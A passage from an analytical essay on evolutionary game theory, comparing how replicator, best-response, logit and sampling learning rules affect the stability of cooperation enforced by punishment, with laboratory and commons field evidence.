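The neutral stability of the cooperator–punisher edge depends on gradual learning. Sethi and Somanathan state that their results hold for any dynamics in which strategies with higher payoffs grow faster and growth rates change smoothly with the population's composition. Under best-response dynamics, by contrast, everyone who reconsiders switches to the strategy with the highest current payoff, however small its advantage.

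In the punisher game, that strategy is to cooperate without punishing whenever there are any defectors and punishers are above the threshold. Defectors and punishers then decline at the same relative rate, so punishers always reach the threshold before defectors disappear. Defecting then pays most, so no cooperative state is even Lyapunov stable. For example, suppose a population has 60% punishers and 40% cooperators, and defectors replace 1% of each group. Punishers fall to the 40% threshold within 0.4 units of time, when defectors still make up 0.7% of the population. After about 5 units in total, 99% of the population defects.

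A third rule, the logit rule, gives a different answer from the other two. Under this rule, people choose each strategy with a probability proportional to e^(payoff/η), where η measures noise. Two strategies with equal payoffs then attract equal numbers of people, which works like a steady, equal inflow of cooperators and punishers.

| Learning rule | Fate of 60% punishers and 40% cooperators after a 1% invasion | Stability of cooperation |
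|---|---|---|
| Replicator | 59.9% punishers, no defectors | neutrally stable |
| Best response | everyone defects | unstable |
| Logit, η = 0.05 | 49% punishers, 0.5% defectors | asymptotically stable |

Stability that comes from a strict payoff advantage is less sensitive to the learning rule. With the bonus of 0.01, all-punish is asymptotically stable under both the replicator dynamics and the best-response dynamics. This is probably the best argument for seeking asymptotic stability through payoffs, although the size of the basin of attraction still depends on the rule. All-punish withstands invasions of up to 56% under the replicator dynamics but only 11% under best response, because under best response people who reconsider take up non-punishing cooperation even if nobody practised it before.

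Some learning rules can make even a strict equilibrium unstable. *Instability of Defection in the Prisoner's Dilemma Under Best Experienced Payoff Dynamics* (Arigapudi, Heller and Milchtaich, 2021) studies the same kind of learning as in Lahkar and Mahanta's ultimatum game, where people try each action a few times and adopt whichever did best. If they try each action only once, everyone ends up defecting. With two or more trials of each, all-defect can be unstable even without punishment.

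In a Prisoner's Dilemma with b = 3 and c = 1, people who reconsider their choice try each action twice, and a small share ε of the population cooperates. Someone who tries cooperating twice meets one cooperator with probability about 2ε. The payoffs are then 2 and −1, which average 0.5, while two trials of defection against defectors earn 0. So about 2ε of those who reconsider choose cooperation, twice the current share, and cooperation spreads. The share of cooperators settles at 28%, which is globally stable.

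Suppose mutual cooperation gives a payoff of 1, mutual defection gives 0, and cooperating with a defector gives −l. All-defect is unstable when l is less than 1/(K − 1), where K is the number of trials. More trials make this condition harder to meet, because the gain from one meeting with a cooperator has to outweigh the losses from K − 1 meetings with defectors. For b = 2 and c = 1, l is exactly 1, so with two trials the result depends on how people break ties.

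Arigapudi and colleagues compare this model with Mengel's survey of 29 laboratory sessions in which people played the Prisoner's Dilemma with changing partners. On average, 37% cooperated. Cooperation fell as l rose, but did not vary with the extra gain from defecting against a cooperator. The sampling model predicts both patterns, whereas a theory in which people make errors when payoffs are close predicts that cooperation should depend on both l and the extra gain.

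The level of cooperation fits the model less well. With the two or three trials that Arigapudi and colleagues consider realistic, the model predicts between 24% and 33% cooperation when l is low enough, and none when l is above 1, the median in the sessions. The average of 37% is therefore more than sampling alone can explain. The comparison is still a reason not to treat the replicator rule as the default for people in a laboratory.

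### What evidence could decide?

Cooperation rates alone can't distinguish the three positions, because cooperators and punishers behave identically when nobody defects. Researchers would have to measure willingness to punish, for example by staging minor violations in many communities repeatedly over several years.

If erosion is the main danger, willingness to punish should decline most in communities with many violations, and cooperation there should later collapse after a shock that other communities withstand. If a restoring force exists, willingness should recover after it falls, for example when several punishers leave. If the mix of punishers and non-punishers depends on newcomers, communities with similar newcomers should end up with similar shares of punishers, whatever their histories. If willingness drifts for decades while cooperation continues, the mix matters little in practice.

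Most of the field evidence concerns behaviour. Drawing on a literature of several thousand case studies, Sethi and Somanathan report that cooperation in the use of local resources generally lasts once communities achieve it, and is very hard to recover once it breaks down. In the Maine lobster fishery, the annual catch showed no trend for a quarter of a century, and the catch per unit of effort was stable. This suggests that any erosion is slow. But we can't tell from catches how many fishers would still act against an intruder, and researchers studying successful management are less likely to choose a community whose norms collapsed long ago.

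Sethi and Somanathan cite two studies that suggest communities are unlikely to punish people who fail to punish, and one, by Acheson, that explicitly rules such punishment out. This kind of punishment could make cooperation asymptotically stable. If it is absent, cooperation in the places studied must last for another reason, which could be slow erosion, a favourable mix of newcomers or some private benefit from enforcing the norm.

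Laboratory experiments show that punishment can stabilise contributions, but they are too short to show whether punishment erodes. *The Drama of the Commons* (2002) describes repeated games in which contributions fall towards zero as defections provoke further defections, but stabilise when players can punish. A population that can absorb 240 small invasions would look stable in such a session.

Historical changes in norms provide a test of random drift. *Tragedy Revisited* (2023) points to the end of duelling in 19th-century Britain and to 20th-century changes in attitudes to smoking, premarital sex and same-sex marriage, which neither competition between groups nor deliberate political choice seems to explain. It finds that drift models make clear predictions but seem too slow for large societies. This objection does not apply to erosion by repeated invasions, because that process does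 not slow as the population grows.
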